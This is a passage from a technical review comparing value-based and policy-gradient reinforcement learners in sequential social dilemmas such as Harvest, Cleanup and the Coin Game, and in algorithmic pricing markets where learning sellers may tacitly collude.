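Agents in Harvest pick apples worth 1 point each from a shared field. The chance that a picked apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within a radius of 3, and it is zero if none remain (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*). This rule creates the dilemma, because cooperating means leaving the last apples of a patch alone, which helps only if the others do the same. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares around itself. It can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

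Cleanup, the game with the polluted aquifer, has the same observation window and the same fines. Hughes and colleagues start each episode with slightly more waste than the level at which apples stop growing, so no agent can get any reward until someone cleans, and agents get no reward for cleaning.

The Coin Game has two agents, one red and one blue, and a coin of either colour that appears at a random place on the grid. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Suppose both agents pick up equally many coins, and a share p of them have the collector's own colour. Each agent then earns

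1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

per coin it picks up. Agents that take every coin they can reach have p = ½ and earn nothing on average. Both agents see the whole grid, so a failure to cooperate here cannot come from a limited view of the map.

### Early results with deep Q-networks and actor-critic agents

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of independent DQN agents in two games. In Gathering, the agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival after two hits. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Each agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. In Gathering, the agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but fired often when apples were scarce and removal lasted a long time.

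When Leibo and colleagues raised the discount factor, agents defected more in both games. They explain that in Gathering, removing a rival brings no immediate reward and helps the agent only later, when it has the apples to itself. Defection in that game therefore requires foresight, so an agent that handles long-term dependencies better would cooperate less.

Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, but to less in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A more capable learner gets better at the harder behaviour, whether that is cooperation or defection.

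Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest with A3C, an actor-critic method. Agents trained on the unmodified rewards failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game, even though their advantage estimates added up several actual rewards before using the critic. Returns longer than one step were therefore not enough to produce a good group outcome.

Hughes and colleagues got agents to cooperate by making them averse to inequality. A penalty for earning more than the others worked best in Cleanup. In Harvest, a penalty for earning less worked better, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined the ones that took too much. The researchers argue that these penalties help because they arrive when somebody defects, so an agent doesn't have to connect its action to damage that comes much later. But the penalties also change the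 incentives, and these agents could observe everyone's recent rewards, which agents without the penalties did not need.

Leibo's group and Hughes's group tested their algorithms on different games, so their results do not show which family cooperates more.

### Both families in the same game

In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) trained DQN and PPO agents in Harvest with a reward of 1 per apple. The DQN agents first stripped the field and later learned to harvest more sustainably, as Pérolat and colleagues had found in 2017. The PPO agents also stripped the field but never recovered, even with prolonged training and different settings.

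This is the opposite of what the long-term explanation predicts, but the evidence is weak. The DQN curve comes from a single run, and DQN needed far more training steps than PPO to reach stable behaviour. Agents in this version of Harvest can also temporarily remove each other from the map, so the apples may have lasted longer partly because fewer agents were there to pick them.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) compares independent Q-learning, independent PPO and several other methods on four games, with five runs each and separate tuning for every game. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a Stag Hunt, the Traveler's Dilemma (in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other) and CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4 by 5 grid. Independent PPO and multi-agent PPO had the lowest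 total rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, two PPO agents together earned 2 per round, the total for mutual defection, when they could have earned 6.

On CleanUp-Lite, soft actor-critic agents did as well as a method that maximised the pair's total reward. Soft actor-critic adjusts a policy, as PPO does, but it also learns Q-values and trains from a replay memory. So PPO's poor results may not be typical of methods that learn a policy. But all agents in these experiments saw the full state, so the comparison does not show what happens under partial observability.

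Other recent papers each use only one family of algorithms. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) trains independent DQN agents, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trains independent PPO agents that share no parameters. Both use a version of Harvest, but the size of the agents' views differs between the two papers, so comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

| Study | Learners | Games | What each agent sees |
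|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | DQN | Gathering, Wolfpack | 16 × 21 squares |
| Hughes and colleagues | Actor-critic | Cleanup, Harvest | 15 × 15 squares |
| *Fairness over Equality* | DQN | Coins, Harvest | 11 × 11 squares (the whole grid in Coins) |
| *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* | PPO | Cleanup, Harvest | 15 × 15 squares in the partial-view runs |
| Caftory and colleagues | DQN and PPO | Harvest | A window around the agent |
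| Morri and colleagues | Q-learning, PPO and others | Matrix games, CleanUp-Lite | Everything |

### Outdated experience and slow credit

Old samples in a DQN agent's replay memory reflect how the other agents used to behave. Anastassacos and Musolesi (2018), in *Learning through probing*, point out that learned Q-values become less relevant as the other agents change, especially when many agents are learning. PPO avoids most of this problem because it discards each batch after a few updates. Leibo and colleagues reduced the problem by constantly replacing old data. Their standard memory held the last 100,000 steps (100 episodes), or 0.25% of a 40-million-step training run.

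Outdated experience can make either action look better. For example, in the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, an agent's partner might go from cooperating 90% of the time to 10%. If the agent's stored cooperative moves date from before the change and its stored defections from after it, cooperating appears to earn 5 × 0.9 − 1 = 3.5 and defecting 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The agent then returns to cooperation, much as the memoryless Q-learners did in the free-rider game. If the stored defections are the older ones instead, defecting appears to earn 4.5 and cooperating −0.5.

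When Leibo and colleagues made the memory ten times larger, their agents defected less in both games. They think more varied experience of the other agent made it easier to dodge the beam or to coordinate a hunt. Caftory and colleagues offer a related explanation for PPO's failure in Harvest. Once all agents take too much, every new batch of data shows only a depleted field and contains no evidence that restraint would help. A replay memory can preserve experience from before the collapse. Repeating the DQN runs with memories of different sizes would test this idea.

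One-step updates are also slow to link actions to delayed consequences. Suppose a table-based Q-learner updates each entry as it plays, and a reward arrives 50 steps after the action that caused it. The reward's effect on the table moves back by at most one step per episode. With α = 0.1, each update moves an entry only a tenth of the way to its target, so the effect takes about 50 / 0.1 = 500 episodes to reach the action's entry. Replay speeds this up by updating old steps repeatedly, but the other agents keep learning in the meantime, and the consequence may have changed before the agent learns of it.

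PPO only partly solves this. Caftory and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so a reward k steps later entered the advantage estimate directly with a weight of (0.99 × 0.95)^k. This weight is 0.54 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. For longer delays, the agents depended on the critic, which can be wrong when observations omit part of the state.

The dilemma would remain even with perfect credit assignment. Suppose a spell of cleaning in Cleanup produces ten extra apples, which five agents share equally, and the cleaner could have picked three apples in the same time. The cleaner gains two apples but gives up three, so an agent that works this out correctly keeps picking apples instead of cleaning.

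### Why policy gradients do well when agents share a payoff

Policy-gradient methods, especially PPO, gained much of their reputation in tasks where all agents receive the same reward. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) explains part of this success with a two-player game called the XOR game. Each player picks action 1 or 2, and both get 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (2022), a plainer account of the same work, calls the general version the permutation game.

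The competing methods in such tasks use value decomposition. They learn a value for each joint action, built from each agent's Q-values, so that the best joint action consists of every agent's greedy action. This cannot work in the permutation game. If agent 1's Q-value is higher for action 1 than for action 2, the method must give the outcome (2, 1) a lower value than the best outcome, although its reward is also 1. If each agent's Q-values are equal for both actions, all four outcomes get the same value.

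Two agents with separate policies avoid this problem. Let p and q be their probabilities of picking action 1. The expected payoff is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to p is 1 − 2q. If the second agent leans towards action 2, the first moves towards action 1, which pushes the second further towards action 2. Agents that share one policy lose this advantage because both pick action 1 with the same probability p. Their expected payoff is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than ½.

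The proof covers value decomposition, not independent Q-learning. A Q-learner with its own table, paired with a partner that usually picks action 2, will value action 1 more highly, and the pair can settle on a best outcome. The proof also doesn't explain why QMIX, a value decomposition method that maximises total reward, fell short of full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma that Morri and colleagues used. The total reward in that game is 6 when neither player defects and falls by 2 with each defector, so a simple sum of separate Q-values could represent it exactly.

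Accurate gradients help in shared-payoff tasks because each agent's gradient also points towards a higher reward for the group, but this is not so in a social dilemma. In a one-round donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, raising an agent's probability of cooperating changes its own payoff at a rate of −1 and the pair's total at a rate of +4. *SocialJax* (2025) shows the effect of this conflict in several grid-world dilemmas, where independent PPO agents earned higher returns overall when they all received the common reward. Agents trained on their individual rewards behaved selfishly and often earned less.

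### Policy gradients that anticipate the partner's learning

The strongest evidence against the claim that policy-gradient learners cooperate better comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). They trained pairs of independent policy-gradient learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 runs, so they almost always defected.

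Both agents saw both previous actions, so hidden moves cannot explain this result. Noisy gradient estimates cannot explain it either, because the researchers got the same result with exact gradients. A stable cooperative strategy was also available. The payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 subtracted from each payoff, so grim trigger is stable when γ is above 0.5, and the agents used γ = 0.96.

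The method that Foerster and colleagues propose, LOLA, differs in what the agent maximises. An ordinary learner increases its long-run reward V₁ as if the partner's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent increases the reward it would get after the partner has taken one learning step of its own. Its update follows

∇₁V₁ + η · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are derivatives with respect to the agent's and the partner's parameters, V₂ is the partner's reward, and η is the size of the partner's step. The extra term combines two quantities: how much the partner's policy matters to the agent, and how the agent's policy changes the direction in which the partner learns.

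A small example shows why this leads to reciprocity. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q regardless of what happened before. The agent cooperates with probability a after the partner defected and a + s after it cooperated, so s measures how strongly the agent reciprocates. The average payoffs per round are

- agent: V₁ = bq − c(a + sq)
- partner: V₂ = b(a + sq) − cq

The ordinary gradient for s is −cq, because returning a favour costs the agent c. An ordinary learner therefore stops reciprocating. LOLA adds a positive term to the gradient for s, η · (b − cs) · b. With b = 2, c = 1, q = ½ and s = 0, the combined gradient is −0.5 + 4η, so reciprocity grows if η is above 1/8. The extra term for a is zero, since unconditional cooperation gives the partner no reason to change, so a keeps falling. The agent moves towards a = 0 and s = 1, which is tit-for-tat. The partner's own gradient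 is bs − c, so it starts learning to cooperate once s exceeds ½.

In a one-round game no such s exists. The extra term is then zero everywhere, and LOLA agents defect like any others.

In the repeated game, pairs of LOLA agents earned −1.06 with exact gradients and −1.17 with gradients estimated from play. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour, while ordinary policy-gradient agents picked up coins regardless of colour. The formula above gives about 0.6 points per coin for the LOLA agents and 0 for the ordinary agents.

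Unlike ordinary learners, however, these LOLA agents could read their partner's parameters. When they had to estimate the partner's policy from its moves, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%, or 0.2 points per coin. *COLA* (2022) also explains that when both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to read the partner's parameters. Its agent plays a long series of episodes against a partner that updates its policy after each one. The agent sees the history of all these episodes, so it can observe the partner learning, and it maximises its total reward over the series.

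Ordinary learners update from a batch of games. If the batch contains 100 games, one action contributes only about a hundredth of the partner's next update, but the updated partner then plays all 100 games. The method therefore credits each action with later rewards from every game in the batch. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network on the same histories without this correction, the agents defected, even though they could still see their partners learn.

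With the correction, learning-aware agents cooperated with each other, but only if their training group also included ordinary learners. They extorted ordinary learners by making cooperation just rewarding enough for the partner to learn it, while taking the larger share themselves. When learning-aware agents used extortion against each other, it led to cooperation. A group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because none of them could observe an ordinary learner.

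The results on CleanUp-Lite were similar. In mixed groups, the learning-aware agents earned more, divided the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less than agents trained with earlier methods did.

These experiments are good evidence that how an agent accounts for other agents' learning matters more for cooperation than whether it uses a policy gradient. Meulemans and colleagues compared only agents that used policy gradients, and some groups cooperated while others defected.

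### Value-based methods built for cooperation

If that is right, Q-learners should cooperate too once their values reflect how partners change. Anastassacos and Musolesi built such a learner. Each agent has a trial policy, called a probe, that plays against the partner's probe while both keep updating. The agent then sums the rewards from the whole sequence, discounting them by a factor of η per update (η here is not LOLA's step size), and trains an ordinary Q-learner on the totals.

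In their game, a lone defector earns 5, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. If a defection leads the partner to defect from its next update on, then over a long sequence defecting is worth 5 + η / (1 − η) and cooperating is worth 3 / (1 − η), so cooperating is worth more when η is above ½. Two agents trained this way learned to cooperate. Q-learners that only predicted the partner's current behaviour did not cooperate adequately, which fits the finding that agents must account for how partners change.

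Reciprocal Q-augmentation, the method that Morri and colleagues introduce, leaves the partner's learning rule out altogether. The agent learns a Q-function for pairs of actions, its own and the partner's, and a model that predicts how the partner will respond to each of its actions. It then adds a second term in which the two players swap places:

Q(own action, partner's action) + w · Q(partner's predicted action, own action).

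The second term uses the agent's own Q-function to estimate what the partner gets, so the agent never needs to see the partner's rewards. This works if the game is roughly symmetric between the two players.

In their prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Let w be the weight the agent gives its partner's payoff. Counting only immediate payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3w to the agent, and defecting is worth 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperation is better in both cases when w exceeds 1/3. The environment's rewards stay the same, but the agent now maximises something close to the pair's total reward, so its success in self-play does not show that a self-interested value-based learner would cooperate. The tested version also trains a soft actor-critic policy, so it is not pure Q-learning.

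An agent that always uses this sum is easy to exploit. Against a PPO agent in the prisoner's dilemma, it earned 0.7 while the PPO agent earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore trained a second, hostile policy by subtracting the partner's term instead of adding it. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how much worse the partner's actions are for it than expected. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps.

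The table gives the total reward per round when a switching agent faced an ordinary PPO agent. In one version the researchers trained the switching agent's policies beforehand and froze them. In the other, both agents learned at the same time.

| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO with a frozen switching agent | PPO with a learning switching agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
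| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

The PPO agent used its ordinary learning rule throughout. It defected against a copy of itself but cooperated almost all the time with the switching agent, which retaliated. The switching agent had no model of PPO's updates, so an agent that reciprocates can steer another agent's learning without modeling that learning.

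Retaliation helped less in CleanUp-Lite, where agents also have to work out who cleans and who picks apples. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14 ± 5, a PPO agent and a switching agent earned 16 ± 2, and a PPO agent and one that always cooperated earned 18 ± 5. The switching agent attacked its partner about twice as often as the cooperative one did, and its PPO partner cleaned somewhat more but picked fewer apples.

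## Pricing simulations in which Q-learning cooperates more than PPO

Economists also simulate learning agents in social dilemmas, but they worry about too much cooperation. Their agents are sellers that set prices, and if all of them keep prices high, they all earn more at the buyers' expense. Economists call this collusion. In the broadest comparisons, Q-learning sellers collude far more than PPO sellers.

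### Price competition as a social dilemma

Most of these studies build on a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In the usual version, two sellers set prices simultaneously in every round, and each unit costs them 1 to supply. Buyers shift gradually towards the cheaper seller, a pattern called logit demand. Seller 1 sells

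e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 stands for buyers who purchase nothing.

The competitive price, 1.473, is the one-round Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price, 1.925, maximises the sellers' joint profit. If sellers could choose only between these two prices, the formula would give seller 1 these profits per round:

| Seller 1's price | Rival charges 1.925 | Rival charges 1.473 |
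|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.118 |
| 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.223 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price means cooperating. The full game has many prices in between, so researchers measure collusion by the profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit of 0.223 and 1 at the monopoly profit of 0.337.

Patient sellers can sustain the monopoly price. A seller's best one-round undercut is to charge about 1.66, which earns 0.41. If the rival then charged the competitive price forever, undercutting would reduce the seller's total discounted profit at any discount factor above about 0.39. The studies described here that discount future profits use factors of 0.95 or more, so their sellers have enough incentive to collude if they can learn to punish undercutting.

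### The first broad comparison

*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) compared five algorithms in three markets, with 50 runs of each combination. Both sellers used the same algorithm and saw both prices from the previous round. One market had logit demand. In another, the standard market, costs were zero and the cheaper seller served all buyers, so the competitive price was 0 and the monopoly price was 0.5. In the third, each seller could supply at most 0.6 units.

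The table gives the share of competitive runs and the average price level, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Deng and colleagues called a run competitive if its average price level was below 0.05. They called a run with a higher average collusive, unless the sellers' price levels differed by more than 0.2.

| Algorithm | Standard market: competitive runs | Standard market: price level | Logit market: competitive runs | Logit market: price level |
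|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table | 0% | 0.83 | 0% | 0.49 |
| DQN | 0% | 0.39 | 38% | 0.06 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0% | 0.38 | 12% | 0.21 |
| PPO, 15 possible prices | 0% | 0.15 | 40% | 0.05 |
| PPO, continuous prices | 46% | 0.06 | 76% | 0.00 |

Under this classification, PPO with 15 prices colluded in every run in the standard market, but the gaps between the possible prices can explain this. If the 15 prices run evenly from 0 to 1, the lowest positive price is 1/14. When both sellers charge it, a seller who raises its price loses every buyer and one who cuts it to 0 earns nothing, so this is a one-round equilibrium. The equilibrium has a price level of 0.14 and a profit gain of 0.27. The PPO sellers averaged 0.15 and 0.27, so they had probably learned to compete as hard as the available prices allowed.

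In the market with limited capacity, Deng and colleagues classified every DQN and PPO run as collusive. They again used 0 as the competitive price, but 0 is not an equilibrium under their demand formula. A seller that charges 0.2 can always sell at least 0.2 units, because its rival cannot serve everyone, so it is guaranteed a profit of 0.04, or 32% of the monopoly profit. PPO with continuous prices earned 38%. With 15 prices, the one-round equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 2/14, which gives 49%, and both DQN and the discrete version of PPO earned 48%. Of these algorithms, only Q-learning earned far more than the one-round equilibrium profit, at 88%.

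The comparison was somewhat uneven because Q-learning ran for 2 million rounds with a discount factor of 0.95, while the other algorithms ran for 200,000 rounds with 0.99. PPO may have colluded less because of its shorter training, since sellers can pass through a competitive phase before they learn to collude. The higher discount factor should make collusion easier to sustain, so it cannot explain the difference. Deng and colleagues also tuned the neural-network algorithms by how quickly a seller learned to match a rival that always charged the competitive price, which may have favoured settings that lead to competition.

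The largest gap is between tabular Q-learning and all the methods that use neural networks. The difference between value-based and policy-gradient methods is less clear. Under logit demand, DQN priced almost as competitively as PPO, even though DQN is a form of Q-learning, and soft actor-critic, which adjusts a policy, colluded more than DQN.

### Later studies disagree about PPO

The same group found a similar ranking in a second study, *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025). They ran each setting 20 times and gave PPO the same 15 possible prices as the other algorithms. Under logit demand, the average profit gain was about 0.6 for tabular Q-learning, 0.1 for DQN and close to 0 for PPO.

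They attribute the difference to how the algorithms use experience. A Q-table changes after every round, so a pair of sellers can settle quickly on a profitable high price. DQN's replay memory and PPO's small policy updates make it harder to settle on such a price. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only the replay memory or the size of the updates.

PPO sellers do collude in some other markets. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) trains pairs of sellers that have limited stock and a fixed number of rounds to sell it, and finds that both DQN and PPO learn to collude. The study lowers DQN's exploration rate and PPO's entropy bonus during training, so exploration fades for both. PPO trained for 1,000 episodes and DQN for 50,000, so PPO does not need more experience than DQN to collude.

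In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained soft actor-critic sellers in the logit market to maximise their average profit without discounting. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. After 50,000 rounds, the average profit gain was about 0.3, close to the 0.29 that Deng et al. (2024) measured for the same type of algorithm. Q-learning needs about a million rounds to settle in this market.

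Frick also reports that PPO reached profit gains above 0.8 within about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. In the same market, Deng's PPO sellers with continuous prices ended with a profit gain of −0.01. Those sellers trained for 40 times as long, so PPO may start with high prices and learn to undercut later. Different settings could also explain the conflicting results. Recording profits throughout a long PPO run would show whether early collusion disappears.

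### Punishment or failure to learn

High prices alone do not show that sellers have learned to collude. Calvano and colleagues count them as collusion only if a scheme rewards sellers for high prices and punishes price cuts. Otherwise, the sellers may simply have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. They point to earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learners with no memory and no weight on future profits restricted output even more than those with both, although punishment could not have deterred them from producing more.

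Random pricing can also look collusive. Two sellers that choose prices at random between 0 and 1 in Deng's standard market would charge the monopoly price on average. Each would earn 1/12 per round, a profit gain of 0.67. In the logit market, Frick puts the gain from random pricing at 0.4. Q-learning sellers had higher gains in these markets, about 0.89 and 0.65 respectively, but sellers could achieve a large part of those gains without learning anything about collusion.

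To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learners train until their strategies stopped changing, then forced one of them to cut its price. The rival cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices. The researchers concluded that the Q-learners had learned collusive strategies by trial and error, without communicating.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) notes that Abada and Lambin (2023) instead attribute such results to imperfect exploration. In the main example from Calvano's group, the exploration rate after t rounds is e^(−βt), with β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, so it falls from 100% to 37% after 250,000 rounds and to 2% after a million. A seller that has not learned the value of undercutting by then may never learn it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) reports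 that later work by Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learners that explored enough.

This finding leaves the dispute open, because heavy exploration also disrupts genuine collusion. A seller cannot learn that undercutting leads to punishment if its rival mostly sets random prices. More exploration also raises the discount factor needed for win-stay, lose-shift to be stable in the repeated donation game. Collusion could therefore disappear either because sellers discover that undercutting is profitable or because random prices make punishment unreliable.

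A more direct test is to hold one seller's strategy fixed and see whether a rival can exploit it. Deng and colleagues did this in 2025 with Q-learners that had already trained against each other. New DQN and PPO sellers learned to charge about 1.6 while the Q-learner stayed near 1.75 or 1.8. The new sellers mostly earned more than the monopoly profit, and the Q-learner earned about the competitive profit. Effective punishment of undercutting would have prevented this. But the Q-learner may rarely have seen such prices in training, so the result shows only that its punishment did not extend to a new rival. It may still have punished its original partner.

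*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) cites work by Epivent and Lambin in which Q-learning sellers punished price rises as well as price cuts. That makes the apparent punishment look more like a general reaction to unfamiliar prices. Banerjee's own DQN sellers followed price rises and answered cuts with cuts, as a collusive strategy should. However, Banerjee defined their actions relative to the rival's current price, such as matching it or going one step below. A seller that always matched its rival would respond the same way without having learned when to punish. Better evidence comes from Banerjee's finding that forced undercuts were unprofitable once the rival had responded.

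Frick applied a similar test to soft actor-critic. One seller made the most profitable one-round undercut, then both followed their learned strategies. The undercut failed to pay in 36% of cases, and in those cases the rival punished it for one round before prices gradually recovered. But after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, it had failed to pay in 41% of cases. Undercutting never pays at the competitive price, so a failed undercut indicates collusion only when prices are also high. When undercutting did pay, the gain was typically only a few hundredths of a percent.

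Collusion between learning sellers can be genuine or spurious. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that such sellers sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible by design, which they call spurious collusion. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, the same group argues that sellers exploring at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Both how and how much sellers explore therefore matter to the dispute.

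### How Q-learners can lock in a high price

Chica and colleagues proved when Q-learners will keep charging a high price for ever. Their sellers see all prices from the previous round, explore for a limited time, and then always take the greedy action. Two conditions are sufficient for the high price to last:

- When exploration ends, every seller values the high price above all others, both after the last exploratory round and after a round in which everyone charged the high price.
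- After a round in which everyone charged the high price, no seller values any other price above what it would earn by charging the high price for ever.

Suppose two sellers can each charge 1.925 or 1.473, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. If both always charge 1.925, each earns 0.337 per round, for a discounted total of 0.337/0.05 = 6.74. Suppose also that exploration ends after both have charged 1.925, when each seller's Q-table has a value of 6.6 for charging 1.925 again and 6.5 for undercutting. Both sellers then keep charging 1.925, so the value of doing so rises towards 6.74, while the value of undercutting stays at 6.5 because they never try it again.

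If the rival always charges 1.925, undercutting once and then returning to 1.925 is worth 0.368 + 0.95 × 6.74 = 6.77, compared with 6.74 for staying at 1.925. The seller would gain by undercutting but never learns this. Chica and colleagues showed that this can happen even when all values start at zero, because every seller may happen to pick the high price throughout the exploration phase. They call this case spurious collusion.

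Their proof gives a lower bound on the probability of this outcome, but with two sellers and 15 prices, that bound can't exceed 1 in 50,625. It covers only one of the many ways to reach a lasting high price, so it does not show how often Q-learners reach one. The same argument works for the competitive price, which sellers can lock in if they happen to explore differently.

Other starting Q-tables and longer exploration can produce strategies that do punish defection. Chica and colleagues give conditions under which the final table contains grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if sellers are patient enough. The high price is then genuine collusion, although sellers never carry out the punishment once they have settled on that price.

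Memoryless Q-learners go through cycles in which outdated estimates repeatedly bring cooperation back. Here, by contrast, the estimated value of undercutting stays out of date permanently and the price never changes. PPO is less likely to lock in a price completely because it keeps sampling actions from its policy, but this difference shrinks if the policy becomes nearly certain to choose one action.

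### When sellers cannot see each other's choices

Q-learners can collude with incomplete information if they still see a consequence of what their rivals did. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had two sellers choose quantities instead of prices. The market price was

price = d − q₁ − q₂,

where q₁ and q₂ were the quantities and the demand level d was either 290 or 310 at random. Competitive sellers would each supply 100 units and perfectly collusive ones 75. Each seller saw only the last market price. A low price could mean that its rival had supplied more or that demand had been weak.

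| What each seller sees | Profit gain with constant demand | Profit gain with varying demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both quantities | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Only the market price | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Hiding the rival's quantity lowered the sellers' profit gain by only 3.4 percentage points when demand varied. When demand was constant, it raised the profit gain, perhaps because a table based on one price has far fewer entries, so each gets more exploration. These gains are less impressive than they look, since sellers choosing at random from the allowed quantities would reach about 66%. But the learned strategies also had the structure of punishment. Each seller supplied more when the last price was lower, so weak demand could start a price war even when nobody had deviated. After a forced deviation, both sellers gradually returned to their earlier quantities.

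Deng and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect when they hid rivals' prices altogether. They let each seller see either both sellers' prices or only its own from the last one, two or three rounds. Q-learners that saw only their own prices from the last one or two rounds charged close to the competitive price. A longer memory increased collusion among Q-learners that saw only their own prices, but reduced it among those that saw both sellers' prices. Hiding rivals' prices had little effect on DQN and PPO.

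This experiment reduced the information available to both algorithm families by the same amount. The Q-learners cooperated less as a result, which supports part of the claim that hidden information hurts Q-learning. However, PPO did not become the more cooperative method, because its prices were already close to the competitive price under logit demand.

Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, found that prices stayed high even when DQN and PPO sellers saw only their own prices and costs. Their markets had three or five sellers, which adjusted their previous price up or down instead of choosing a new one. Average profits were slightly lower than when sellers could see all prices, and results varied less. PPO was more profitable than DQN, whereas Deng's studies usually found the opposite.

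Schlechtinger and colleagues suggest that sellers could infer rivals' prices from their own profits. The sellers learned from their profits, but did not use them as inputs when choosing their next price. A trained seller without internal memory therefore could not have responded to a rival's price cut, so punishment is an unlikely explanation for the high prices. The researchers ran each setting only five times. The sellers also often went through cycles where some priced above the monopoly level while another served the market, which makes the result hard to compare with studies in which sellers settle on one price.

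### Why the ranking differs from the lattice papers

Q-learning cooperates more than PPO in Deng's markets, but the lattice papers report the opposite for their modified versions of PPO. The results agree for unmodified PPO, which also cooperated less than Q-learning on the lattice when cooperation was costly. Four differences between the experiments could affect the ranking.

| Difference | Pricing simulations | Lattice simulations | What pricing studies have tested |
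|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Usually two | 40,000, with twelve others affecting each payoff | Small increases in the number of sellers |
| Memory of others' actions | Usually both prices from the last round | Unclear for Q-learning in the main comparisons | Both families with and without rivals' prices |
| Exploration | Often fades to almost nothing | Unclear for Q-learning in the main comparisons | More exploration for Q-learning |
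| Incentives | Ordinary profit | Punishment, a bonus or pretraining for the successful PPO variants | Different markets, but none of these additions |

More sellers usually mean less collusion. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion among Q-learners declined but remained substantial with three or four sellers. In Frick's simulations, the average profit gain fell from about 0.3 with two soft actor-critic sellers to 0.25 with three. Schlechtinger and colleagues found no decline in prices as the number of sellers grew. All of these markets are much smaller than the lattice, but extra sellers seem more likely to shrink Q-learning's lead than to make PPO collude.

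Prices also depend on whether sellers use the same algorithm. Bichler and colleagues tested simpler learners that choose prices without observing past ones, and added Q-learning for comparison. High prices lasted only when a few sellers all ran the same version of Q-learning or of a method called UCB, which gives extra weight to prices whose profits are still uncertain. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly became competitive. The main lattice comparisons also gave every agent the same algorithm, so mixing algorithms cannot explain the different ranking. But using a single algorithm limits what either set of experiments can show about mixed populations.

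If Q-learning's high prices come mainly from exploration that ends too soon, changing how long the algorithms explore could change which one cooperates more. A study could test this by running Q-learning and PPO with exploration that fades at comparable rates, then running both with exploration that never ends. The study with limited inventories let exploration fade for both DQN and PPO, and both colluded, but it did not test them with exploration that never ends.

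Only a change in incentives is known to have made PPO cooperate on the lattice. Deng's 2024 study partly tests whether incentives have the same effect in pricing, because limited capacity makes undercutting less profitable. With continuous prices, PPO's average price level rose from 0.06 in the standard market to 0.24 in the market with limited capacity. We would expect this from a learner that follows its one-round incentives, as plain PPO did on the lattice when it switched to cooperation at r = 5. A test closer to the lattice variants would fine sellers for undercutting, or first train them in a market where high prices are profitable within a single round, and apply the same change to Q-learning.
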